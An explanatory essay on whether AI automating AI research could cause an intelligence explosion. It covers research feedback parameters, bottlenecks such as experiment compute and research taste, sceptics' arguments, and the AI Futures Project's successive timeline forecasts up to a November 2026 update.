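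In a simplified case where AI does all the research on both software and chips, the size of its workforce depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. If the same law of research applies to each sector, progress accelerates when their r values add up to more than 1. Software progress with an r of 0.8 would slow down on its own but would accelerate alongside hardware with an r of only 0.3. Forethought cites estimates that r was about 7 for computer hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though it thinks these may be too high.

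The wider economy adds another feedback loop, because income from AI products pays for more chips, which can run more AI researchers. Epoch AI puts r for the US economy at only about 0.25 to 0.32, but still thinks growth is likely to accelerate if AI automates research and the stock of compute also grows.

These loops take longer than software research because new chips need factories. A forecaster who thinks r for software is 0.8 might expect a burst of software progress that fades, followed years later by a slower acceleration as new hardware arrives. Governments would have much more time to respond to that than to a software explosion.

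### Why the question needs experiments

More years of the same historical data would make the estimates of r more precise but not much more reliable. The number of researchers, compute and software quality grew together, so we can't tell from their history how much progress would have continued if only one of them had grown.

Experiments could help to estimate these parameters separately. To help estimate α, a company could give randomly chosen research teams different amounts of compute and measure how far the teams with less fell behind. Giving some teams twice as many AI agents would help to estimate p. Both experiments could be fairly short. Measuring β would take longer, because researchers would have to make a long series of improvements to the same system and record how much more work each one took.

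AI agents make this kind of study more practical. A laboratory could have many groups of agents work separately on the same task, such as training a small language model as cheaply as possible, and vary the amount of labour and compute across groups. It could repeat a small project like this a hundred times, which nobody could do with the history of image recognition.

However, the results might not apply to the largest models. Testing whether a method that works on a small model also works on a leading one can require a full-scale training run, which only a few companies can afford. It would also help to know how much past software progress came from better data. If people supplied much of that data, automated researchers working without them might not sustain the same rate of improvement.

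Companies could make existing estimates more useful, without running any experiments, by reporting how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring such reports. Outsiders could then see how much labour and compute went into research, instead of guessing from staff numbers and published papers.

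## Testing the feedback loop against bottlenecks

Forethought assumes in its equations that extra AI researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If labour and compute are equally important, multiplying the number of researchers by a thousand always multiplies research effort by about 32, before allowing for duplicated work. If labour replaces compute less well than this, the feedback loop could stall soon after it starts. Poorly chosen experiments, slow training runs or too few people to check the results could also hold it back.

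### Compute for experiments

An AI researcher with a new idea usually has to test it by training a model, which takes chips. If every idea needed a fixed amount of compute to test, extra researchers would only lengthen the queue. Labour and compute would then be complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other. When the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1, the gain from extra researchers has an upper limit. If compute starts with a weight of γ, the limit is

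(1/γ)^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table uses the CES function that Kwa used for code, but applies it to labour and compute. It sets γ to one half and keeps the number of chips fixed.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 32 times | None |
| 2 | 266 times | None |

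If σ is 0.5, no number of AI researchers could more than double the company's research. Whitfill and Wu show that under such a limit, software progress could keep accelerating only if each improvement made further ones easier to find. They consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion too. If σ is above 1, compute matters so little in the long run that the historical estimates of r need no reduction to account for labour being only half of research.

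To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more a company shifts towards whatever has become cheaper, the more easily it can replace one with the other. Their first version gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, a company uses about six times as much compute per researcher when pay doubles relative to the price of compute. This makes compute and researchers look like good substitutes.

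But leading models also grew over those years, and an experiment may need to grow with them to be informative. The second version therefore counts how many experiments near the size of a leading model a company can afford. These experiments became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, and σ came out at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

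Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year, and no direct data on research compute. They applied one ratio to every company and year, taken from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. In the second version, this assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, below 1, if they calculate compute prices differently. But the limit at 0.89 would be roughly 300 times the original research effort, so a company might not notice it for years.

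A common reply to the compute objection, that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, works only for research that doesn't need experiments at the frontier. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't increase the number of frontier experiments, because the same method also improves the leading model, and frontier experiments have to keep up with it.

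AI could also get around the limit by learning more from small experiments. A researcher who can predict a leading model's behaviour from experiments a thousandth of its size can run a thousand times as many. However, Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with James Tillman and Tom Davidson, argues that some of the best ideas only show their benefits at large scale. Examples include the transformer and "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each input. Automated researchers limited to small experiments might have tested both and rejected them.

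Companies could now measure σ much better than Whitfill and Wu could. A company could give some teams a hundred times as many AI agents as others, but the same compute. Those teams would do roughly twice as much research as the others if σ were 0.5, and about thirty times as much if it were 2. Doubling a team's labour would reveal much less, because its research would increase by 33% in the first case and 46% in the second. Repeating the test with more compute would help show whether a small gain came from a shortage of experiments or from agents duplicating each other's work.

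### Choosing which experiments to run

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them, so good judgement can partly replace chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models exercise this judgement on eight research problems, such as selecting training data. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote all the code, so differences in coding skill couldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard.

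Claude Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Attempts cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months. When Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the estimated chance that better taste alone could produce runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, though they call this a naive extrapolation.

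The problems were unusually convenient, with a clear score that took minutes to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of them, the efficiency of both models they tested fell by about half, although the sample was too small for the drop to be statistically significant. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring how much compute they used, improved much more slowly than efficiency, doubling about every 15 months with no acceleration.

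None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Perhaps nobody can invent much in 40 hours on one chip. The AI and the experts differed more clearly in how they handled chance variation. The best experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored gains smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

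TasteVal doesn't test whether AI can choose the research problem, and models look weaker in studies that come closer to testing this. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language technology and asked them to propose and rank small follow-up experiments, five at a time. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments. Three AI models judged the results and rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new.

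The models were much worse at ranking their experiments than at thinking of them. Their first choice was the one the judges valued most 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But Kanke found no clear evidence that the models' first choice was better than the experiment they had written down first. The study had no human researchers for comparison, and the models had been told that every experiment would run, so they had little reason to rank carefully.

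*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. The test measures agreement with researchers' opinions, which may not match how well the research would turn out.

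The hardest test so far is the shadow evaluation that Salvaggio's essay describes, in which agents worked on the questions behind unpublished papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was given six days and $3,000 of model use for each of two papers. The agents managed the engineering, but the papers' original authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

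The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and two papers are a very small sample. Opus 4.8 is also weaker than the best model in TasteVal. Even so, the two studies are easy to reconcile, because models now seem to be as good as experts at working towards a defined target but much worse at deciding whether they have answered an open question. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects something similar for the field as a whole. He thinks models will be superhuman engineers within a few years, which will make experiments far easier to run without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

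Cindy Wu, a listener of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, objected that defining a measure AI can't game is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that AI research has enough defined targets for this not to matter much. His examples include how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. His best answer is that real advances tend to show up on many measures at once. For example, researchers built the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. A company that tracks many measures is therefore harder to fool, though somebody still has to notice when a change improves all of them without being a real advance.

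Copies of a model also share its judgement. On one of Kanke's seven papers, all eight attempts by the four larger models began by proposing the same check of the same argument. Salvaggio argues that a self-improving loop needs variety and that agents with the same training tend to converge. Such convergence would reduce the effect of extra parallel labour in Forethought's equations, because a thousand copies with the same idea do little more than one. Companies could mix different models. Kanke's results give some reason to think this would help, because two of the six models produced two-thirds of the less obvious experiments that went beyond the original paper.

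Kanke proposes a better test, in which an agent gets a fixed budget and decides which of its experiments to pay for, while human researchers get the same budget for comparison. If agents used the money better than good researchers did, without anyone supplying a score, the need for judgement would no longer be a strong reason to expect the loop to stall.

### Waiting for models to train

Many discoveries speed up research only after a company has trained a new model that uses them. Suppose a company spends eight months finding improvements and four months training the next model. If AI makes the research eight times as fast, each new model takes five months instead of twelve. Even if the research took no time, each model would still take four months.

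However, the company can use better methods to shorten training. If its methods become ten times as efficient, it can train a model as good as the last one in 12 days, or keep training for four months and use the whole gain to make the model better. It could also train for 38 days, with about three times the effective compute of the previous run. So the company has to trade off better models against more frequent ones, but it can still improve both.

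Progress can accelerate without meeting Ord's condition for a singularity, which is that the time per generation shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each generation took four months but brought a larger improvement than the last, progress would still speed up, though people would have four months between models to react.

Some improvements also need no new training. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, its compute efficiency rose by an estimated 38%. The benefit is uncertain, since the interval runs from a 14% loss to a 118% gain, but a company could make such a change within a day.

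A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it still has to wait for one experiment to finish before using the result to design the next. This delay matters most for ideas that only show a benefit at large scale, because testing them takes the longest.

Companies could show how much training time matters by publishing the intervals between their models, including ones they use only internally, and how much each model improves between training runs. If the intervals stay long and the improvement per generation stops growing while AI does more of the research, training time may be the limit. If much of the improvement comes between runs, training time matters less.

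### Human review, and output that doesn't become progress

If people have to approve each result before others build on it, research can't go faster than they can read, no matter how many agents are running. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that when AI can do only some parts of research, each extra unit of compute used to run it adds less value if the number of people stays the same.

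*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating two kinds of software progress. Greater efficiency gets more AI work out of each chip, while greater capability reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. If the tasks are complements, a company with a million efficient agents may still have to wait for the few people who can do the remaining tasks. Forecasters should therefore ask how fast the human-only share is shrinking as well as how many AI researchers a company can run. The model leaves out limits on compute for experiments, so it covers only the human bottleneck.

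AI may be able to take over some of the reviewing. The agents in the shadow evaluations sent their papers to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. In this case AI was better at finding problems than at fixing them, so review might be easier to automate than the judgement needed to act on it. But a company also needs reviewers to recognise good work, and the evaluations don't show that these reviewers can, because they never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds.

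Even if review keeps up, more output may not lead to more progress. The number of scientific papers has grown exponentially without a matching increase in progress. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) call this the production-progress paradox in *Could AI slow science?*, and argue that AI could make each scientist more productive without helping science as a whole. They think science adapts to technological shocks less well than a market does, although it is better at rewarding truth. They say AI has so far strained many scientific processes to breaking point.

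Narrowing is one way this could happen. According to the title of a 2026 *Nature* paper by Hao and colleagues (cited in The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system*), AI tools "expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus". If every scientist moves to the questions that AI handles best, each can publish more while the field as a whole explores less. The duplicated proposals in Kanke's study suggest that AI researchers could have the same problem.

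An AI company has some protection against this. It has little reason to reward staff for the number of papers they publish, its managers can move people and chips away from a crowded topic, and each new model's performance gives some indication whether the research worked. METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast, which suggests that at least some of the extra output there has become real progress. But the company's code output had risen at least eightfold, so most of the increase did not lead to faster improvement. To see whether the problem is getting worse, a company could track how much improvement it gets per hundred experiments. If that falls as fast as the number of experiments rises, the additional AI researchers are running more experiments without producing more progress.

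### The sceptics' main arguments

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, accepts more of the case for an explosion than most sceptics do. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), he supposes that AI improves itself with full autonomy, but still concludes that the feedback loop is about five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He denies that each generation of AI speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. He argues that companies already need exponentially more resources just to maintain their pace, and that they may also need better AI to do so.

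If the strength of Naam's loop corresponds to r, his conclusion implies an r of about 0.1 to 0.2. With the other values from Forethought's central case, each doubling of software efficiency would then take 2.3 to 6.5 times as long as the last, and the loop would fade after a few doublings. An r of 0.1 to 0.2 is well below 0.4, the lowest value in Forethought's range, and far below the 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan, Winter and colleagues report, even after allowing for fixed compute. Either the two sides are measuring different things or one of them is badly wrong.

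Naam also argued in September 2026 that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment of Anthropic six weeks later weakens this argument but doesn't refute it, because a loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace for a while, especially at a company that is also adding staff and chips. Naam says he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who now works at Google DeepMind, questions how long the feedback loop would last. In a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, recorded on 27 November (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he accepts that AI will help with AI research. But he doubts that a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data could support efficiency gains of many orders of magnitude, enough to fit ten years of progress into perhaps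 six months. He gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence is too weak to justify more. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

Erdil's doubts about data go back at least to 2025, when he, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu made Mechanize's case for richer training environments. They rejected the premise that models could learn a whole job from narrow exercises. If AI needs practice in real workplaces to learn judgement, faster research inside a data centre can't supply all of that practice.

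Kokotajlo replies that AI's inefficient use of data is one of the problems automated researchers would fix, and that it would "melt away relatively quickly" as progress accelerated. This is partly circular, because inefficient use of data might prevent the acceleration that is supposed to fix it. But Kokotajlo needs only the initial burst of progress from automating research, which could happen even if r is below 1. If AI learned to use data much more efficiently during that burst, the feedback loop could continue.

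A study by Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, gives some evidence about whether data progress depends on people. The study, which Patel funded, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, than better designs did. This supports Erdil less than it might seem to, because the data improved mainly through better filtering and better ways of generating synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do that work, so automated researchers could probably do it too. Davidson, in Forethought's podcast, also doubts that data would stop an explosion. However, Han's result concerns text for pre-training, and better filtering can't provide a record of how a product decision turned out a year later.

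A company could test Erdil's premise on a small scale by giving agents a fixed number of chips and a fixed stock of human data, then counting how many times they could double training efficiency before the gains ran out. Three or four doublings would support it. Ten or more, each arriving at least as quickly as the last, would be strong evidence against it, although the largest models might still behave differently.

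## Putting a date on automated coding and what follows

A date for automated coding depends on how good AI is at programming now, how fast it is improving, how good it has to become, and how much it speeds up its own development. The AI Futures Project has published its guesses at these numbers several times since April 2025, along with its models and its reasons for changing its mind. In 2025 it moved its dates later, mostly because of corrections to its model, not news about AI. In 2026 it moved them much earlier.

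### AI 2027's two methods

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined a company that automates coding in early 2027 and builds a superintelligence by the end of that year. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the first step, the arrival of a superhuman coder, would happen. To meet their definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. This is a somewhat higher bar than the Automated Coder.

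Their simpler method extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons. In March 2025 the best public model had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle real tasks that take top experts about six months. He converted this to ten work-years on METR's scale, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

Getting from 15 minutes to ten work-years takes about 16.3 doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, the figure Lifland and Jurkovic used, AI would get there in April 2031. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the one before, the date would be April 2028. Lifland gave each of these patterns a 45% chance and left 10% for growth that slows down. He then accounted for AI speeding up research, which brought the dates forward, and his median was August 2027.

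Their other method starts from RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored research-engineering tasks, which they expected AI to master in about 2026. They then listed what AI would still have to learn and estimated how many months each item would take at the 2024 pace of progress. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

| What AI still has to learn | Lifland's median, in months | FutureSearch's median, in months |
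|---|---|---|
| Finishing longer tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Handling large codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or a detailed specification | 6 | 18.3 |
| Managing several connected projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Being fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 74.6 |

The largest disagreement is over work without tests or a detailed specification, where sceptics expect people to keep their advantage. Lifland admitted that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, but that the effect on real work had been smaller than he expected.

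After weighing both methods and some outside factors, Lifland put his median for a superhuman coder at 2030, Jurkovic at 2028 and FutureSearch at 2033. All three medians are later than the scenario's date of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose that date because they thought it the most likely single year, which can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

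AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and covers the stages that follow. For each stage, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without AI and then how much AI would speed them up.

One stage runs from a Superhuman AI Researcher to an AI that is vastly better at research than any person. The median estimate was that people would need 19 years to complete this stage, and that AI would speed up software progress 25-fold at the start and 250-fold at the end. If the speed-up grows exponentially as the work proceeds, the stage takes about three and a half months. The forecast's median dates for the two milestones are July and November 2027, four months apart.

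The next stage, reaching superintelligence, would take people a median of 95 years, with an 80% interval from 2.4 to a million years. If AI speeds up the work by a factor that rises from 250 to 2,000, the median falls to about two months, but the top of the interval is still more than 1,600 years. The forecast's median date for superintelligence was April 2028, and its interval ran past 2100. The scenario's date of December 2027 was therefore one of a very wide range of possibilities.

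### The dispute over the curve

The best-known criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal. titotal argued that the forecasters had little justification for the accelerating curve, and that the curve fitted METR's earlier results badly when extended backwards.

The curve also largely determines the forecast date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, however long the tasks a superhuman coder must handle. Raising the requirement from ten work-years to 1,200 delays the milestone by only four months. Assuming that AI in March 2025 could manage only 15-second tasks, a sixtieth of the original starting horizon, also delays it by only four months, so the forecast depends little on how capable AI was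 then.

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters apologised for publicising a graph that didn't represent a typical run of their model. They dropped one of their arguments for acceleration and agreed that their RE-Bench dates fitted poorly with their time-horizon forecast. But they still thought acceleration was plausible, because an AI that outperforms people at every task length must have an infinite time horizon.

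Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson. The revision made acceleration less likely at short horizons than at long ones, and better accounted for software improvements getting harder to find. The time-horizon method's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the other method's from December 2028 to March 2030.

Lifland and Jurkovic later disclosed a coding error as well. They had intended AI's contribution to the pace of research to grow exponentially from its present level, but the program made the whole pace grow exponentially. If AI made research 1.1 times as fast now and 8.5 times as fast when the milestone was reached, the speedup at the halfway point should have been 1.87, but the program used 3.06. The error made the median date about nine months earlier.

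Later measurements haven't settled the dispute. By November 2026, the doubling time would have been about 2.5 months on the accelerating curve and 4.5 months under steady growth. METR measured 3.6 months, which is between the two.

### Later, then sooner

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), released that December, pushed the dates later by years. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was 2030 and Lifland's was mid-2032. Kokotajlo had added a year to the model's result and Lifland about a year and a half, partly to allow for mistakes they hadn't found.

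To compare the old and new models, the group ran both with Lifland's median inputs and the same milestone, the superhuman coder. The old time-horizon method gave January 2027 if growth accelerated, while the new model gave December 2031. About two years of the difference came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated. About one year came from slower growth in compute and staff, and about another from treating compute for experiments as a limit on research. Revised inputs accounted for the remaining year, including about seven months because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than expected.

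A very fast takeoff was also less likely in the new model. With Lifland's inputs, better research taste alone, with no extra chips or better coding, made each doubling of AI's research speed-up arrive sooner than the last in 38% of runs. In his median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the last, whereas in the *AI 2027* model each had taken about 30% less time. Superintelligence could still arrive quickly, because compute keeps growing in the new model. Lifland gave a 30% chance that it would arrive within a year of the Automated Coder, and 60% within three years.

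By April 2026, the AI Futures Project had moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. Recent models had continued the faster trend in time horizons, so they shortened their estimates of the doubling time, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months. Revising an assumption about what full automation requires can therefore move the date as much as a new measurement does.

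### Extrapolating uplift

In August 2026 the group adopted a method that doesn't need a required time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolated coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding work. An AI that gives no help has an uplift of 1, so they assumed that the gain, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially:

months to an Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

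Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the required uplift at 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings or about 21 months, and the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Other inputs give different dates:

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 6.6 | May 2029 |
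| 2 | 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 3.5 months | 6.6 | July 2028 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 2.7 | May 2027 |

An uplift of 1.2 is the upper end of the range Kokotajlo drew from METR's second trial with developers, while Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in spring 2026. Assuming a present uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 cuts the present gain to a fifth but delays the milestone by only a year, because the gain doubles so quickly. The required uplift matters even less, since using the full AI Futures Model's value of 32 would add about four months. By contrast, Lifland's 2025 interval for the required time horizon ran from a month to 1,200 years.

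The doubling time has the weakest evidence. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, 4. The gain above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The second poll concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good for its date, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

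If staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time is still right, but it would be wrong if they exaggerated more about the better model. Kokotajlo also cites a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI made research staff 1.7 times as productive overall. If the earlier poll was accurate and the true figure at the time of the later one was 1.7, the gain doubled every 4.7 months, even without the correction for Mythos Preview.

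Estimates of the starting point also differ. In its simplest case, Kwa's calculation from Anthropic's code output implied that coding was already about eight times as fast in the second quarter of 2026. With that starting value and Kokotajlo's other inputs, the Automated Coder would arrive in March 2027. However, padded and unimportant code probably makes the eightfold figure too high for this purpose.

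The group combined this method with time horizons and a forecast based on AI companies' revenue. All three gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the inputs for all three methods. The group also acknowledged that it might have unconsciously favoured numbers that supported its existing views.

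The overall forecasts in August still varied a great deal, even though all of them assumed that companies would go as fast as technically possible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

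Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the date the simple formula gives with his inputs. In the full model, AI speeds up its own development, which shortens the doubling time as the arrival of the Automated Coder gets closer.

### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, the group moved its dates again because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The AI Futures Project inferred that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues checked their August forecasts and found that even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

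A reconstruction of the *AI 2027* scenario reaches 1.7 in about April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update. Reality was five months ahead of the scenario by this measure, but behind on most others. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and later at about 75%.

The update gives several dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

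| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research uplift per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI leads | Late 2027 |
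| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software progress can feed on itself | During 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The group got the February date by running the model many times with inputs drawn at random and keeping only the runs in which AI's contribution in November 2026 matched the estimate from METR's report. In those runs, AI typically had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and half of the runs reached the milestone by February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because AI's contribution was growing more slowly in the runs that met both conditions.

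After weighing these results, all the authors expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI, which matches top experts at nearly every cognitive task, before 2028. The change was especially large for Lifland:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | | 2030 |
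| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

In August, Lifland's median forecast for an AI that could automate coding was 2030. In November, he expected an AI that could also replace researchers to arrive more than two years before that.

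### Whether the update went too far

Filtering treats 1.7 as an accurate measurement, but much of it comes from METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that the speed-up is at least 1.7, and thinks METR's findings are ten times as likely if that is true than if it is false. The probability then rises to 29%, so a smaller speed-up is still more likely than not. The factor of ten is invented for this example, and even a speed-up of 1.5 would be a reason to move the dates forward. But because the model gave a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance, a forecaster also has to consider that the model is wrong, in which case the few runs that match may be a poor guide to what comes next. The group looked for errors in the model but couldn't reach strong conclusions about what had gone wrong.

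The methods also rely on much of the same information. Nearly all of the recent evidence comes from Anthropic, and some of it consists of the impressions of Anthropic's staff.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the group may have credited AI with gains that came from chips. METR ruled out faster growth in compute for training models, but not in compute for experiments. By Greenblatt's rule, twice as much experiment compute as the old trend implied would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no help from AI. If experiment compute was that far above trend, and overall progress was 1.9 times as fast, AI contributed a factor of about 1.5, not 1.7.

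Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly did increase experiment compute, because more productive researchers can make better use of it. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips because AI had made them more productive, AI is still an indirect cause of the extra progress, which partly undermines the objection. The objection still matters for the forecast, because a company can't keep increasing its compute as easily as it can copy its software.

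He also tests the high uplift figures by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, then by Greenblatt's rule Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than its AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute, which implies AI made them only about 1.3 times as fast. However, OpenAI's question compared its best AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so this estimate leaves out whatever researchers had already gained from GPT-5.2. Asking what people would give up is still a better way to measure productivity than asking them to pick a multiple, because they have to think about what they would lose.

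Even if the 1.7 is right, it is better evidence about when AI will automate research than about what happens afterwards. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly towards early automation but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. He thinks that doubling the pace through extra labour rules out the most severe compute bottlenecks, but not bottlenecks that appear later. If extra chips caused part of the doubling, it rules out less. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but Davidson argues that METR's findings are only limited evidence that it will.

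Tadepalli applies the same distinction to TED-AI. People who expect TED-AI late usually accept that AI could automate AI research, but expect it to lack data for other fields. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives them little reason to change their minds. The group therefore relies much more on its model for its 35–65% probability of TED-AI before 2028 than for its forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher.

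### Forecasts that differ

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks people were right to move their dates forward but that some went too far. He puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He compares this with other forecasters' new dates, some of which concern quite different milestones:

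| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% for 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| METR's simple model, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
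| Experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |

Until recently, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics, and he expects something similar in AI research. His forecast assumes that AI research has enough clear measures of success for AI to learn it in much the same way it learned mathematics. If choosing good research questions requires a different kind of training, progress in mathematics is a poor guide to when superintelligence will arrive.

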